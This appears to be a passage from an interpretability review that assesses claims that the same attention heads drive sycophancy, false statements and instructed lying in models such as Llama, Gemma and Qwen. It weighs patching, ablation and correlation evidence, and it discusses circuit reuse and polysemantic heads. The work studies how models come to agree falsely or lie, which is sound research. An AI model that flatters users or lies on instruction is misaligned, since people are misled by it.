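The median share across 12 models was 67%. In all eight models where Pandey shuffled heads within layers, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 matched the real overlap. Agreement between datasets was only somewhat higher than agreement between the two behaviours. In Llama-3.3-70B, a later version of Llama-3.1-70B, the two behaviours shared 51 of 72 heads, while two sycophancy lists from different question collections shared 61.

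In both pairs of prompts, one prompt contains a false claim and the other doesn't, so the shared heads may only be responding to false claims. The overlap doesn't show that these heads make the model agree with a user or lie. Prompts that tell the model to lie are a more relevant comparison for behavioural modes. Their overlap with sycophancy was mostly smaller, at 6 of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 26 of 72 in Llama-3.3-70B, although it reached 25 of 34 in Qwen3-8B.

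The ranking also measures how much a head's output changes, not how much the head affects the answer. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, Pandey also ranked heads by patching. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for false statements shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but it is a much smaller share than the 66% in the table. Pandey did not patch single heads in the 70-billion-parameter models, so we don't know how many of the 57 are among the heads that switch the answer.

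Path patching in Gemma-2-2B measured the effects of 275 connections between heads on the two behaviours, and these effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.993. Across the 216 connections that were also used in instructed lying, the pairwise correlations between the three behaviours ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, a model from a different company, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because a few large effects can dominate them. Suppose one connection has an effect of 10 in both behaviours, and the other 274 have unrelated effects with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation would also be about 0.993. Using a rank correlation, or leaving out the connections with the largest effects, would show whether the smaller effects also agree.

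### The same heads, another direction

Pandey also tested opinions, where no answer is factually right. In Llama-3.1-70B, 24 heads ranked in the top 72 for all three of sycophancy, false statements and opinions, compared with about 0.01 heads expected by chance. But the direction in the residual stream that separated agreement from disagreement on opinions was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14.

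Ranking heads by the size of the change in their output can't detect whether a head sends the same signal in two cases. If a head's output changes by (3, 0) for a false statement and by (0, 3) for an opinion, its score is 3 in both cases, but later layers receive different signals. In the top 20 heads for sycophancy and false statements, the changes were at least partly aligned on average, with mean cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81 in six models. In most of these models, however, some heads wrote in opposite directions for sycophancy and false statements.

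Ranking heads by size can be misleading. In Gemma-3-27B, which Pandey excluded from this analysis, the first layer's heads have outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers, so they dominate any such ranking. Eight of the top 15 heads for sycophancy and false statements were the same, but the average cosine between their changes was only 0.06.

Ablating the shared heads also had inconsistent effects across models. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing them raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help this model contradict the user, but it can judge statements without them. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the corresponding heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. If the same mechanism were at work in both models, we would expect sycophancy to change in the same direction.

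In the largest models, patching the heads had some effect, while ablating them did no measurable harm to the behaviour:

| Model | Gap closed by patching these heads | By random heads | Damage from averaging out these heads | From random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

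Patching the selected heads at 70 billion parameters closes 13% of the gap, which is too little to call them sufficient by any reasonable threshold. Pandey nevertheless describes them as sufficient but not necessary, and suggests that other heads take over when they are missing. Evidence of self-repair in other models makes this plausible, but the simpler explanation is that most of the behaviour depends on other parts of the model.

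Pandey makes a stronger claim of sufficiency, based on ablating every head in a model and then restoring the top ones. Restoring a single head in Phi-4 produced sycophantic answers on 41% of the prompts, compared with 1% in the intact model. But a model with one working head has lost most of its abilities and may just say "yes" more often. The much higher rate is also a reason to doubt that the head reproduces the intact model's behaviour.

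### Exchanging one set for another

A more direct comparison is to patch the heads selected for one behaviour on prompts that test another. Suppose that on lying prompts, the lying heads recover 0.8, the heads from a hint study recover 0.6 and random heads from the same layers recover 0.05. The hint heads then gain 0.55 over random heads, which is 73% of the lying heads' gain of 0.75. Patching only the heads on both lists, and then only the others, would show whether the shared heads are responsible. The hint study's test on left-out cues was a version of this comparison.

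A researcher can also test how general the signal is by replacing the activations themselves with those from a source prompt that has different content. Wessel did this for the three-token patterns described earlier, such as ABA and ABB. The circuit has three stages: the first represents the tokens as variables, the second continues the pattern of variables, and the third retrieves the actual token. The second stage resembles induction, except that it works on roles such as "A" and "B" instead of particular tokens.

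Wessel copied the outputs of the second-stage heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In the shuffled version, the source prompt used the same rule but had no tokens in common with the target. Accuracy on ABA patterns was:

| Model | No patch | Source with matching tokens | Source with other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
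| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

The shuffled source never contains the right token, so these heads can't be passing on the answer. In Llama, they seem to carry only the rule. In Gemma and Qwen, the shuffled patch produces only 69% and 52% of the improvement, so the heads probably carry information about particular tokens as well.

The circuit also works without any examples in the target prompt. Patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads, from the second and third stages, raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. Patching random heads had no such effect. The target prompt was the same in both cases, and the rule in the source prompt determined the answer.

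Wessel then replaced the second stage with a function vector. Adding the vector, scaled up 25 times, to prompts without examples raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy was still 65% with the second-stage heads zeroed, but only 13% with the third-stage heads zeroed. The vector can therefore substitute for much of the second stage, but it depends on the third stage to turn the rule into a token.

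Comparing tasks stage by stage also reveals differences that a single overlap figure for the whole circuit would hide. On puzzles such as "a b c becomes a b d", the leading heads for the second and third stages were again 14.0 and 18.6, but different heads led the first stage.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's name-completion circuit were also in its circuit for a task about the colours of objects. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to act as they do in name completion. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap, because the researchers could predict from one circuit how to fix the other.

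### When one head does several jobs

A model can also use the same head for unrelated purposes in two behaviours. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from each line break to the previous one. They found that on ordinary text it also joins the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. A search on line breaks and a search on dates could both select this head, but the overlap would not be evidence of a common mechanism.

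Even a well-tested account of a head may cover only part of what it does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities is in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head from the earlier Zambia example attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This pattern explained some of the head's behaviour on ordinary text, but many examples didn't fit it.

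Luger and colleagues quickly check whether a head does separate jobs by plotting the main directions of variation in its queries, keys and outputs. For the line-width head, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. For the head that selects multiple-choice answers, the points formed one continuous cloud, so they lean towards interpreting it as a single general behaviour. They treat such plots only as a source of hypotheses, since a visible difference may have no effect on later layers. For a head that appears in both a lying set and a hint set, patching its output from one behaviour into the other would test whether a difference in the plots matters.
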